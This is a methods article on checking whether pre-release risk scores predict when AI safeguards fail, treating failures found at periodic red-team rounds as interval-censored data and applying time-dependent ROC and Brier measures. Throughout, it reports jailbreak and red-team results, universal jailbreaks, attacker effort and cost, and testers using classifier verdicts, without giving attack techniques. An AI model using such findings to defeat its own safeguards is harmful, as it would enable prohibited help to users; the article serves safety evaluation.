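# Measuring how well pre-deployment risk scores predict safeguard failures that are seen only at periodic red-team rounds

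## The problem and the statistics it needs

Before an AI model is released, its developer or an outside auditor may give it a fixed risk score, which is meant to be higher for models whose safeguards will fail sooner. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a deployed model from giving prohibited help or taking prohibited actions. Checking whether the score predicts early failure means comparing it with what happened after release, which is difficult because failures are found only when somebody tests for them. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when events in patients are detected only by scans. They use the time-dependent ROC curve, adapted to events that happen unseen between two inspections.

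A deployment is one released model version with one set of safeguards, followed from its release onwards. In one example, the developer gave a deployment a risk score of 0.7 before release. At month 3, testers held a red-team round, a bounded period in which they try to make the safeguards fail, and did not succeed. They held another round at month 6 and made the safeguards fail.

The event of interest is the first failure, meaning the earliest moment at which an attacker could defeat the safeguards by a standard fixed in advance. A new attack technique can cause this even if the model doesn't change. If the safeguards hold at the month 3 red-team round and fail at the month 6 round, we know only that the first failure came after month 3 and no later than month 6, which statisticians write as $(3,6]$.

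The score of 0.7 cannot yet be judged as a good or bad forecast, because it comes from a single deployment. Judging the score requires comparing deployments to see whether those that fail early tend to have higher scores than those that last longer.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and testing before release cannot anticipate every later failure. Developers still make forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to predict a candidate model's behaviour by simulating its deployment, and reports that this generally outperforms traditional evaluations. Such a forecast could be reduced to a risk score. We would still need to check whether the score ranks deployments correctly half a year later, using records like $(3,6]$, which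 give only the interval in which a safeguard failed.

### Survival, hazard and censoring

Write $T$ for the time from release to first failure. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to an event, describes $T$ by two functions. The survival function is the probability that a deployment gets past time $t$ unbroken:

$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

The hazard is the rate of failure at time $t$ among the deployments that are still unbroken at that point:

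$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}.$$

The hazard and the survival function $S(t)$ can each be calculated from the other (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part I*). For example, if the hazard is constant at 0.1 per month, then $S(t) = e^{-0.1t}$, so a deployment has a 74% chance of getting past month 3 without a failure and a 55% chance of getting past month 6. The chance that it fails in $(3,6]$ is the difference, about 19%. When we know only that the failure time $T$ lies in an interval $(L,R]$, estimators start from the probability of that interval, $S(L) - S(R)$.

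Censoring means that the record gives a range for $T$ in place of a value. There are three kinds:

- Right censoring: the deployment was still unbroken at the last round, at month 12 say, so $T \in (12, \infty)$.
- Left censoring: the very first round, at month 3, already succeeded, so $T \in (0, 3]$.
- Interval censoring: round $L$ was clean and round $R$ found the failure, so $T \in (L, R]$.

The first two are special cases of the third, with $R$ set to infinity or $L$ set to zero. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* uses this notation for male survivors in Sierra Leone, whose return visits showed only whether the virus had cleared from their semen since the previous visit.

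Most common survival methods assume right censoring only. They need an exact date for each event that happened and a date of last contact for everyone else. Audit records may contain no exact event dates. Johansen, Lundbye-Christensen and colleagues (2021) note in *Regression models for interval censored data using parametric pseudo-observations* that medical researchers commonly substitute the midpoint of the interval or the date of the examination that found the event. Standard software can then run, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) say in *Predictive Accuracy of Markers or Risk Scores for Interval Censored Survival Data* that the results are biased, and they built their own estimator to avoid this.

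### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

In the simplest case, which ignores time, each deployment has either failed or not failed, and a threshold flags every deployment whose score lies above it. Sensitivity is the share of failed deployments that are flagged, and specificity is the share of the others that are not. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz, 2020) traces the curve to the Second World War, when it was used to measure how well radar operators could tell enemy aircraft from flocks of birds.

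The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed deployment has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unfailed one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every failed deployment has a higher score than every unfailed one.

Here are six invented deployments, with the one from the opening as B. Testers hold a round every three months, up to month 12.

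| Deployment | Risk score | First failure, in months | Status at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0, 3] | failed |
| B | 0.7 | (3, 6] | failed |
| C | 0.6 | (6, 9] | not failed |
| D | 0.5 | (3, 6] | failed |
| E | 0.3 | (9, 12] | not failed |
| F | 0.2 | (12, ∞) | not failed |

A threshold of 0.65 flags A and B but misses D, so sensitivity is 2/3 and specificity is 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches D but also falsely flags C, so sensitivity rises to 1 and specificity falls to 2/3. The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one failed and one unfailed deployment, in which the failed deployment has the higher score. Three failed and three unfailed deployments make nine pairs, and the failed deployment scores higher in all of them except D against C, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

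That calculation used only the order of the scores. Inácio and colleagues count this as an advantage of the curve, because any transformation that preserves the order leaves the curve unchanged. An auditor can therefore compare a score that runs from 0 to 1 with one that runs from 0 to 500. For the same reason, a high AUC does not show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of failure.

The ROC curve does not depend on how common failure is, so it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose a threshold has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 each. If half of all deployments fail, 80% of the flagged ones will fail. If one deployment in twenty fails, only about 17% of the flagged ones will fail.

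### Putting time into the curve

In the table, "failed" meant "failed by month 6". The date by which the score has to predict failure is the horizon, $t$, and a different horizon sorts the deployments differently. The cumulative/dynamic ROC curve makes this explicit. With $X$ for the risk score and $c$ for the threshold, Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, give the definitions as

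$$\text{sensitivity}(c,t) = P(X > c \mid T \le t),$$

$$\text{specificity}(c,t) = P(X \le c \mid T > t),$$

$$\text{AUC}(t) = P(X_i > X_j \mid T_i \le t,\ T_j > t).$$

"Cumulative" means that the cases at $t$ are all the deployments that have failed by $t$, and "dynamic" means that the controls are those that have not, a group that shrinks as deployments fail. Deployment C is a control at month 6 and a case at month 9. With C counted as a case, every failed deployment in the table outranks every unfailed one, so the AUC rises from AUC(6) = 0.89 to AUC(9) = 1. Because the AUC can change with the horizon even when the scores do not, an AUC is incomplete without its horizon.

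The incident/dynamic version counts only deployments that fail exactly at $t$ as cases and compares them with those that fail later. Kamarudin and colleagues recommend this version when exact event times are known, and the cumulative version when a particular date is of interest. The cumulative version is therefore the natural choice for audit records.

Months 6 and 9 were convenient horizons because testers held rounds then, but month 5 is harder. A had failed by that time, and C, E and F had not, but B and D are known only to have failed in $(3,6]$, which contains month 5. Díaz-Coto, Martínez-Camblor and Corral-Blanco call such subjects undefined in *Cumulative/dynamic ROC curve estimation under interval censorship*. AUC(5) is a perfect 1 if only B had failed by month 5 and a mediocre 0.75 if only D had, and nothing in the records favours either case. One can list the possibilities by hand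 for six deployments, but sixty would require an estimator that spreads each undefined deployment over its interval in some defensible way, and any such estimator relies on assumptions.

### Three assumptions

The medical methods share three of them.

Inspection times must be non-informative, meaning that the timing of a round gives no information about the failure time beyond the interval itself. Johansen and colleagues call this a standard assumption for interval-censored data and explain that it lets the analyst treat the examination dates as fixed and ignore how they came about. ROC methods need a slightly stronger assumption because they also involve a score. Wu and colleagues assume that the inspection times are independent of the event time and the marker taken together (in medicine, a marker is the measurement that corresponds to the risk score), and Díaz-Coto and colleagues likewise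 require independence from both. A hospital that scans everyone every two months comes close to meeting this assumption, but an auditor who sends testers first to the deployments with the worst scores violates it, because the inspection times then depend on the score.

The detection probability, the chance that a round finds an existing failure, must also be 1. This assumption is easy to miss because the notation implies it. If we write $(3,6]$, we assert that the safeguards were sound at month 3, but the testers established only that they could not break them in the time they had.

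Finally, deployments must be independent of one another. Wu and colleagues multiply the patients' individual likelihoods together, which requires independence, and Díaz-Coto and colleagues assume an independent random sample to prove that their estimated curve converges to the true one. One patient's tumour does not grow because another's did, but two deployments on the same base model can fail under the same attack in the same week.

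### Cancer scans, and the gap in AI

Patrick Heagerty and colleagues introduced the cumulative/dynamic curve in a 2000 paper, and other methodologists took it up. By 2017 Kamarudin and colleagues could count 18 ways to estimate time-dependent ROC curves from censored data. Very few methods handle interval censoring. Wu and colleagues developed one around a trial in advanced lung cancer, where radiologists looked for tumour growth every two months for two years, then every six months for three years. Growth happens between scans, so no patient has an exact date of progression. They tried their estimator on two biological markers from the trial and got AUCs at 12 weeks of 0.50 and 0.55. They concluded that neither marker was much help, and an auditor should be prepared for the same result with a risk score.

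The method of Díaz-Coto and colleagues came from research on hepatitis C, where doctors learn at a check-up that liver scarring has reached an advanced stage but not when it did. The implanted defibrillators that Johansen and colleagues studied may be the closest medical parallel to a safeguard. A lead is the wire that connects the device to the heart, and in one type the inner conductors can work their way out through the insulation. Ordinary check-ups may find no electrical problem, and doctors need dedicated X-ray imaging to see the fault. According to *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025), engineers also encounter interval censoring whenever they test the lifetime of equipment by periodic inspection.

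As of December 2026, there appears to be no published work that applies a time-dependent ROC method for interval-censored data to AI safeguards, though a small literature uses other parts of survival analysis. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) is the nearest example. Topol tested three small open models on 60 harmful prompts, repeating each prompt word for word until the model complied or had refused ten times. Phi-3 Mini complied with 52% of the prompts, Llama 3.2 with 10% and Qwen 3 with 7%. Topol plotted survival curves for all three and remarks that survival analysis has seen "limited application" in AI safety evaluation. But the experiment measures time in attempts, and the attempt that succeeds is known exactly, so the only censoring is right-censoring at ten attempts.

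Related studies measure time in other units. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, measure time to first jailbreak by the number of attack strategies tried, and estimate how the language of the attack shifts the hazard. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count the outputs a model generates before an unsafe one. *Time-To-Inconsistency* counts the dialogue turns before a model contradicts itself, which is not a safeguard failure.

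*EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning scores for robot failure, is the only study that comes close to the ROC side of the problem. It measures how well a score separates eventual failures from eventual successes among the episodes still running at a given moment. The paper states that this is not the cumulative/dynamic AUC. None of this work covers whole deployments that are scored before release and fail on unknown dates between audits.

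## Fixing the failure, the clock, the score and the purpose in advance

Before the first round, the auditor has to write down what counts as one deployment, what counts as its failure, how to measure time, which score the study will test and what people will use that score for. Different answers can make the same score look excellent or worthless, so an auditor who chooses them after seeing the records may unintentionally favour those that make the score look better.

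### What counts as one deployment

The deployment is a better unit to score than the model, because one model can be deployed with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is on general release, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. A risk score computed from the weights alone would be the same for both, although their safeguards could fail at very different times.

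One product can also have several sets of safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts that look risky get a stricter refusal boundary, while approved security professionals can get a looser configuration called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit-writing tasks in the ordinary configuration and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Red-teamers who log in with the wrong kind of account are testing a different deployment, so the audit plan should name the configuration.

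The time it takes to break a model's safeguards can differ greatly between harm categories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model that took experts much longer to break on biological misuse than on other requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for the other requests. If an audit pools all categories, the first failure will nearly always come from the weakest one, and a score that predicts biological failures very well will look useless.

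The simplest remedy is to keep the deployment as the unit and analyze each harm category separately. If every pairing of a deployment with a category were its own row, 20 deployments and five categories would make 100 rows, but the five rows from one deployment would share model weights and most safeguards, so they would carry less information than five separate deployments.

### What counts as a failure

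The lowest possible threshold for failure is a single harmful answer. This is easy to record, but almost every deployment would reach it immediately. AISI found that some systems answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, than about jailbreaks that must be redesigned for each request. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every exchange needs far more effort and gets worse results. AISI also looks at the quality of the answers, and the universal jailbreaks it has found extract prohibited information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

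The criterion "works across many requests" still needs a numerical threshold. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and after further fixes it solved none. Whether 10% counts as a failure depends on the threshold. An auditor could defend a threshold of 5% or 50%, but only if it was chosen before the result was known.

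The list of requests matters as much as the percentage. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Using a developer's own list is convenient, but lists may differ in difficulty, so a study that ranks deployments from several developers should use the same list for all of them.

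The grading rule also needs to be set in advance, because different measures may move in opposite directions. When Talokar and colleagues used prompts that named the tools available to GPT-5.1, the share of successful attacks fell from 49.8% to 38.6%, while a separate measure of how much of the harmful task the model carried out rose from 31.4 to 36.7. The margins of error are wide, but the paper gives a plausible reason for such differences: a model can satisfy the attacker from its own knowledge without using the tools that the second measure tracks.

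Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can get hold of it. An auditor could use this scale to define failure as the first jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above.

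Two features of the scale would cause problems in a study that runs for years. First, Anthropic measures the gain in capability against the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been rated severe in December 2021 but rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for judging present danger, but in an audit the same jailbreak would count as a failure one year and not the next. Second, Anthropic lets assessors raise the level above the calculated one at their discretion. It would be safer for an audit to use the calculated level and compare every jailbreak with the tools that existed on a fixed date.

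If a study doesn't define failure in writing beforehand, someone has to decide afterwards what counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Without that definition, a study that included Fable 5 would have had to side with one of them, knowing which answer would make the risk score look more accurate.

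### When a failure begins

In this method, the failure time $T$ is the date from which a weakness exists. The date when somebody finds it depends on how hard people look, and the date when somebody misuses it, if anyone does, depends on who wants to attack and whether anyone notices. A score could predict one of these three dates well and the others badly.

Fable 5 also shows how large the gap can be between when a weakness first exists and when it is discovered. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. If the company's count is right and failure is defined as any working jailbreak, then $T = 0$. If the first official round had taken place at month 3, the record would have been left-censored at $(0,3]$, or more exactly $[0,3]$, and no one could have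 told from it whether the weakness was present on release day or appeared in week ten.

The same company counted 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That is a large improvement, but a study of first failures would miss it because all three deployments have $T = 0$.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If a study counts safeguards as failed whenever somebody with unlimited time could break them, every deployment has probably failed at release. The study would then have no unfailed deployments to compare with the failed ones, so AUC$(t)$ would be undefined at every horizon.

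The standard therefore has to limit the attacker's effort. Under a hypothetical standard, a deployment fails if two experts with ordinary product access, working for 20 hours, can find one method that succeeds on at least 40 of 50 listed requests. A deployment that would take them 60 hours to break at release passes at that point. If somebody publishes a new technique in month 5 that cuts the work to ten hours, the deployment fails in month 5, whether or not anyone tests it then.

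### Calendar time or attacker effort

Effort can also serve as the clock itself. Talokar and colleagues had an automated attacker try to get tool-using agents to carry out harmful tasks. It devised a strategy, pursued it for up to ten turns, and moved on to the next if that failed, with a limit of ten strategies. If $S$ is the number of the first strategy that works, the discrete-time hazard is

$$h(s) = P(S = s \mid S \ge s),$$

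the chance that strategy $s$ succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. With a constant hazard of 0.2, about 11% of tasks would remain unbroken after ten strategies, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. Those tasks are right-censored at ten.

The paper scores each model by adding up the share of tasks broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. Early breaks weigh more because a task broken by the second strategy counts in nine of the ten shares, while one broken by the tenth counts in only one. To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues fitted a Cox model, which assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every step. Switching from English to Telugu multiplied the hazard for Qwen3-Next by somewhere between 0.44 and 0.74, and switching from English to Urdu multiplied it for Gemini 3 Flash by somewhere between 1.18 and 2.08.

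This clock measures how much of one attacker's fixed repertoire an unchanged model can withstand. An auditor who asks whether safeguards will hold until month 6 also has to account for techniques invented after release. A model might resist all ten strategies in March and fall to the first new one tried in September. The study also tested 176 prompts per model in English, which is plenty for a survival curve, but only five models, so anyone ranking deployments would have five data points.

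Official red teams measure effort in hours. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a system released six months later. More recent figures come from the developers' system cards and from CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

| Deployment tested | Testers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older of two systems, 2024–25 | AISI | Broken in 10 minutes | AISI |
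| Newer of the two | AISI | Broken in over 7 hours | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Broken within 6 hours | CNAS |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | AISI | Broken within hours for single-turn conversations, within days for agentic work | CNAS |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | AISI | Broken in every round, often within hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Four private companies | No jailbreak that met the criteria | OpenAI |

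The tests in the table differ too much for their results to be ranked. AISI's testers of GPT-5.6 could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see its classifiers' verdicts as they worked, which real attackers cannot do. The companies that tested Astra also saw blocking decisions, but a jailbreak counted only if it widened what the model would do and left its abilities intact. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that its own automated searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and that it added mitigations for them.

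An hour of red-teaming also varies in strength. OpenAI notes that the same companies return from launch to launch and refine their methods. Six hours in April 2026 may be a much stronger attack than seven hours in 2025, so a shorter time does not necessarily mean weaker safeguards.

The clock in this study should be calendar time since release, with effort held as constant as possible from round to round. But a release can be interrupted, as when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launch and later redeployed it. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand whether the clock starts at the first launch, whether it runs while nobody has access, and whether a relaunch with altered safeguards starts a new deployment.

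### Which score is on trial

The developer should record the score before release, together with the prompts, grading method and exact configuration that produced it. The configuration matters because developers fix what their tests uncover. If OpenAI had used the 10% success rate of its best GPT-5.6 jailbreak as a risk score, it would have been scoring safeguards it never released. The later 0% could be too low, because OpenAI had made its fixes in response to that same attack.

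The score also must not be tuned on the rounds used to evaluate it. In the earlier table, three of the six deployments had failed by month 6. A score made of random numbers has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking those three above the other three, which gives an AUC of 1. An auditor who tries 20 such scores has a 64% chance of finding at least one with an AUC of 1. Choosing weights or thresholds to fit the records is a milder form of the same search, and the remedy for both is to test the final version on deployments that were not used to choose it.

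The most obvious candidate for the risk score is the success rate of known attacks. In a post about the development of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations and that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Using the percentage of requests not refused as the risk score gives 8.5 for Astra and 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap may exaggerate the difference between the two models. For the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that the older models refuse less often for that reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which guards against a good score from a model that has merely learned the test. The fixed tests also leave out the classifiers and other production safeguards that an attacker faces after release.

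A related score counts a model as safe only if it withstands all of $n$ attempts. The definition has to specify $n$, because a model that fails on 1% of independent attempts withstands all of them 90% of the time when $n$ is 10, but only 37% of the time when $n$ is 100.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, forecast a model's attack success rate without running thousands of attacks on each deployment. They send a small sample of prompts to many models, turn the answers into vectors, and use these to place models that answer similarly close together on a map. They can then estimate a new model's attack success rate from nearby models whose rates are already known. In tests on 79 models, they combined this estimate with each new model's own results on 50 prompts to identify the most susceptible quarter, and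 reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

At 50 prompts, however, 84% of the weight in the combined forecast went to the model's own results. The map helps most with five prompts or fewer. Adding new models also shifts the map, so an auditor who used this score would have to freeze the set of reference models as well. Helm and colleagues predict the success rate on a benchmark of 2,622 existing attacks, and nobody has yet shown that this rate predicts how long safeguards last.

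The score could also be the cost to an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and its estimates vary more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, so those two costs are right-censored and cannot be used to determine which model is safer. FAR.AI published the figures after Fable 5's launch, so they could not serve as a pre-release score for it, but a developer could run the same kind of test before a launch.

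General capability seems to be a poor choice of risk score. AISI compared models' results on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA results accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI thinks safeguard strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. This suggests that a record of that effort might make a better score than any knowledge test.

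### What the score is for

AUC$(t)$ is the right measure if the purpose is to rank deployments, for instance to decide which of two needs closer attention. However, it averages over every threshold, and an auditor with a small budget will use only a strict one.

Two invented scores, P and Q, both have an AUC of 0.75. P ranks half of the failing deployments above every sound one and scatters the other half at random among the sound ones. Q ranks every failing deployment above the lower half of the sound ones and scatters them at random among the upper half. If the auditor can tolerate false alarms on 10% of the sound deployments, P catches 55% of the failures but Q catches only 20%. For triage, where a flag triggers extra testing, the auditor should fix the false-alarm rate in advance and report the sensitivity at that rate.

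Whoever receives the flags will want to know how many of them are right. This is the positive predictive value,

$$\text{PPV}(c,t) = P(T \le t \mid X > c),$$

which fell from 80% to 17% in the earlier example as failures became rarer. Take the same sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, with 10 of 100 deployments failing by the horizon. The threshold flags 8 of the 10 that fail and 18 of the 90 that do not. Only 8 of the 26 flagged deployments fail, or 31%. That may be quite acceptable if a flag means another week of testing, but it would be hard to justify blocking a release on such a flag. The same threshold is more useful for reassurance, since only 2 of the 74 unflagged deployments fail.

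Some developers may want to state a probability, such as a 30% chance of failure within six months. Ranking measures cannot check a claim like that. The Brier score can. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i(t)$ and the outcome $Y_i(t)$, which is 1 if deployment $i$ has failed by $t$ and 0 if it has not:

$$\text{BS}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(p_i(t) - Y_i(t)\bigr)^2.$$

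If we read the six risk scores in the earlier table as probabilities of failure by month 6, their Brier score is 0.14 (lower is better). Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays at 0.89, but the Brier score worsens to 0.235, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

A low Brier score can mislead when failures are rare. If 10% of deployments fail, a forecaster who gives every deployment a 10% chance of failure scores 0.09 without distinguishing riskier deployments from safer ones. An auditor should therefore publish that baseline next to the forecasts' Brier score.

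## Turning audit records into intervals and choosing a horizon

Each red-team round produces a date and a result. The analyst has to reduce a deployment's rounds to one interval $(L,R]$, where $L$ is the deployment's age at the last clean round and $R$ is its age at the round that found the failure. Age is counted from release, so two deployments tested on the same day usually get different values.

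The running example from here on has twelve invented deployments, whose letters are unrelated to those in the earlier table of six. One auditor tests A, B, G and L every three months after release. Another tests the remaining eight on fixed calendar dates four months apart. Developers released C, D, F, H and K on one of those dates, so their rounds fall at ages 4 and 8 months. E, I and J came out a month before one of the dates, too late to be tested in that round, so they had their first round at age 5 months.

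| Deployment | Risk score | Rounds, by age in months | Interval | Status at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 3 failed | (0, 3] | failed |
| B | 0.85 | 3 clean, 6 failed | (3, 6] | failed |
| C | 0.80 | 4 clean, 8 failed | (4, 8] | undefined |
| D | 0.74 | 4 failed | (0, 4] | failed |
| E | 0.66 | 5 clean, 9 failed | (5, 9] | undefined |
| F | 0.60 | 4 and 8 clean | (8, ∞) | not failed |
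| G | 0.55 | 3 clean, 6 failed | (3, 6] | failed |
| H | 0.47 | 4 clean, 8 failed | (4, 8] | undefined |
| I | 0.40 | 5 and 9 clean | (9, ∞) | not failed |
| J | 0.33 | 5 clean, 9 missed | (5, ∞) | undefined |
| K | 0.25 | 4 and 8 clean | (8, ∞) | not failed |
| L | 0.12 | 3, 6, 9 and 12 clean | (12, ∞) | not failed |

### Coding the records

A and D failed at their first round, so their intervals start at 0. F, I, J, K and L have not failed a round yet, so $R$ is infinite and $L$ is the age at the last clean round. The date of the analysis does not affect the interval. K may be 11 months old at the time of analysis, but its $L$ is 8 because nobody has tested it since month 8.

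A missed round is neither clean nor failed, so the analyst codes the record as if the round had never been planned. If testers had missed B's round at month 3, B would be $(0,6]$. Treating J's missed round at month 9 as clean would change $(5,\infty)$ to $(9,\infty)$ and count J as a certain survivor at month 6, although its status then is unknown. A deployment that has a score but has never had a round is $(0,\infty)$. This interval gives no information about failure times, but the record should stay in the file so that readers can see how many scored deployments were never tested.

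Real rounds also differ in how much time and access the testers have. Under the hypothetical standard from earlier, a deployment fails if two experts with ordinary access can break it within 20 hours. If the experts stop after eight hours without finding anything, they have not shown that the deployment would survive 20. If they first break it in hour 35, it has passed. The UK institute's testers could see the safety classifiers' verdicts when they tested GPT-5.6, and a break made with that help doesn't prove that someone with ordinary access could have done the same.

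A clean result therefore moves $L$ only if the test was at least as strong as the standard, and a break sets $R$ only if the test was no stronger than the standard. Scope matters too. If failure in any harm category counts, a round limited to biology can reveal a failure but can't show that the deployment is clean. A round whose result can't be used for either $L$ or $R$ is recorded as missed.

A round can also last several days. If testers work from day 90 to day 100 and find nothing, the cautious choice for $L$ is day 90, because they may not have had time to try a technique published on day 98. For $R$, the analyst can use the day the testers met the standard. Sometimes the cause of a failure has an exact date, as when a developer's update accidentally switches off a classifier and the safeguards fail from that moment. The analyst can then set $L = R$, which Díaz-Coto and colleagues allow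 as an exact observation. A jailbreak that outsiders publish between rounds should not be recorded as an ordinary round, because outsiders publish only when they succeed.

### When an ordinary AUC is enough

If testers examine every deployment at exactly age 6 months and their rounds find every failure that exists, then every deployment's status at that age is known. Counting pairs, as in the earlier table of six, therefore gives AUC(6) directly. Rounds before month 6 would narrow the intervals without changing this AUC.

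An auditor who cares about only one horizon should therefore try to schedule a round at that age for every deployment, though this is inconvenient for a red team that prefers to test all deployments in the same fortnight. Even a round held a few days early or late can leave it unclear whether a failure began before the horizon. With a six-month horizon, a failure that testers find at 6.2 months, after a clean round at month 3, may have begun in the six days after the horizon, and a clean round at 5.8 months leaves the last six days before the horizon uncovered.

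Staggered releases and missed rounds make special methods necessary. In the example, the quarterly auditor happened to test A, B, G and L at month 6, so their status at that age is known. The calendar auditor tested none of the other eight at that age, but D had already failed by month 4, and F, I and K were still sound at month 8 or 9, so their status at month 6 is also known. The status of the remaining four is unknown, because C, E and H failed during intervals that contain month 6, and J was last tested at month 5, when it was sound.

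In general, a deployment has failed by $t$ if $R \le t$, has not failed by $t$ if $L \ge t$, and has undefined status at $t$ if $L < t < R$. A deployment with $L = t$ counts as not failed because a clean round at exactly age $t$ means that $T > t$. Díaz-Coto and colleagues class this case as undefined in their text, but their formula correctly gives it zero probability of having failed by $t$.

The four undefined deployments could have failed or survived in $2^4 = 16$ combinations. AUC(6) is highest if C and E, which have high scores, had failed by month 6 and H and J had not. The six failed deployments then outrank the six survivors in 35 of 36 pairs, all except G and F, which gives an AUC of 0.97. AUC(6) is lowest if H and J had failed and C and E had not. Only 25 pairs are then in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.69.

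Those bounds require no assumption about when failures tend to happen, but they do assume that the recorded intervals are correct. They also don't account for sampling variation, and another twelve deployments would produce a different range. An auditor can calculate the bounds in an afternoon, and any single-number estimate that assigns each undefined deployment one status or the other must fall between them.

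### Choosing the horizon

The range depends strongly on the horizon:

| Horizon (months) | Failed | Not failed | Undefined | Possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90–1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.78–0.96 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.69–1.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.69–0.97 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.80–0.94 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.78–1.00 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.75–1.00 |

Month 3 has the narrowest range, but only one deployment, A, is certain to have failed by then, and it has the highest score. At month 12 the problem is that too few deployments are known to have survived, since only L has a clean round that late. Month 8 gives the auditor much more data, because five of the deployments reach a scheduled round at that age if they last long enough.

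An auditor can legitimately choose a horizon by counting how many deployments will have a round near each age, because the schedule is set before there are any results. Choosing to report AUC(8) after looking at the AUC column in this table would be the same mistake as trying 20 random scores and keeping the luckiest.

The horizon should be chosen to suit the decision the score is meant to support, not the schedule of rounds. If a developer reviews its safeguards every six months, it needs to know which ones will fail before the next review, and AUC(8) does not measure how well the score predicts that. The auditor should keep the six-month horizon and move the rounds to fit it. If two decisions need different horizons, the plan can include both, with one marked as primary.

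Enough deployments must also have been out for at least as long as the horizon. A horizon of 18 months would suit a slow regulatory process, but if most of the deployments came out last spring, almost none will be known survivors. Waiting is then better than extrapolating beyond the records, although a developer may have replaced most of those deployments before the wait is over.

### Where in the gap did the failure happen?

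The probability of B's record is $S(3) - S(6)$. A failure at 3.1 months and one at 5.9 months produce the same record, so no analysis of B's record can tell them apart. Other deployments give a little information about the timing because their rounds fall at different ages. J was still sound at month 5, which is weak evidence that deployments in general survive that long.

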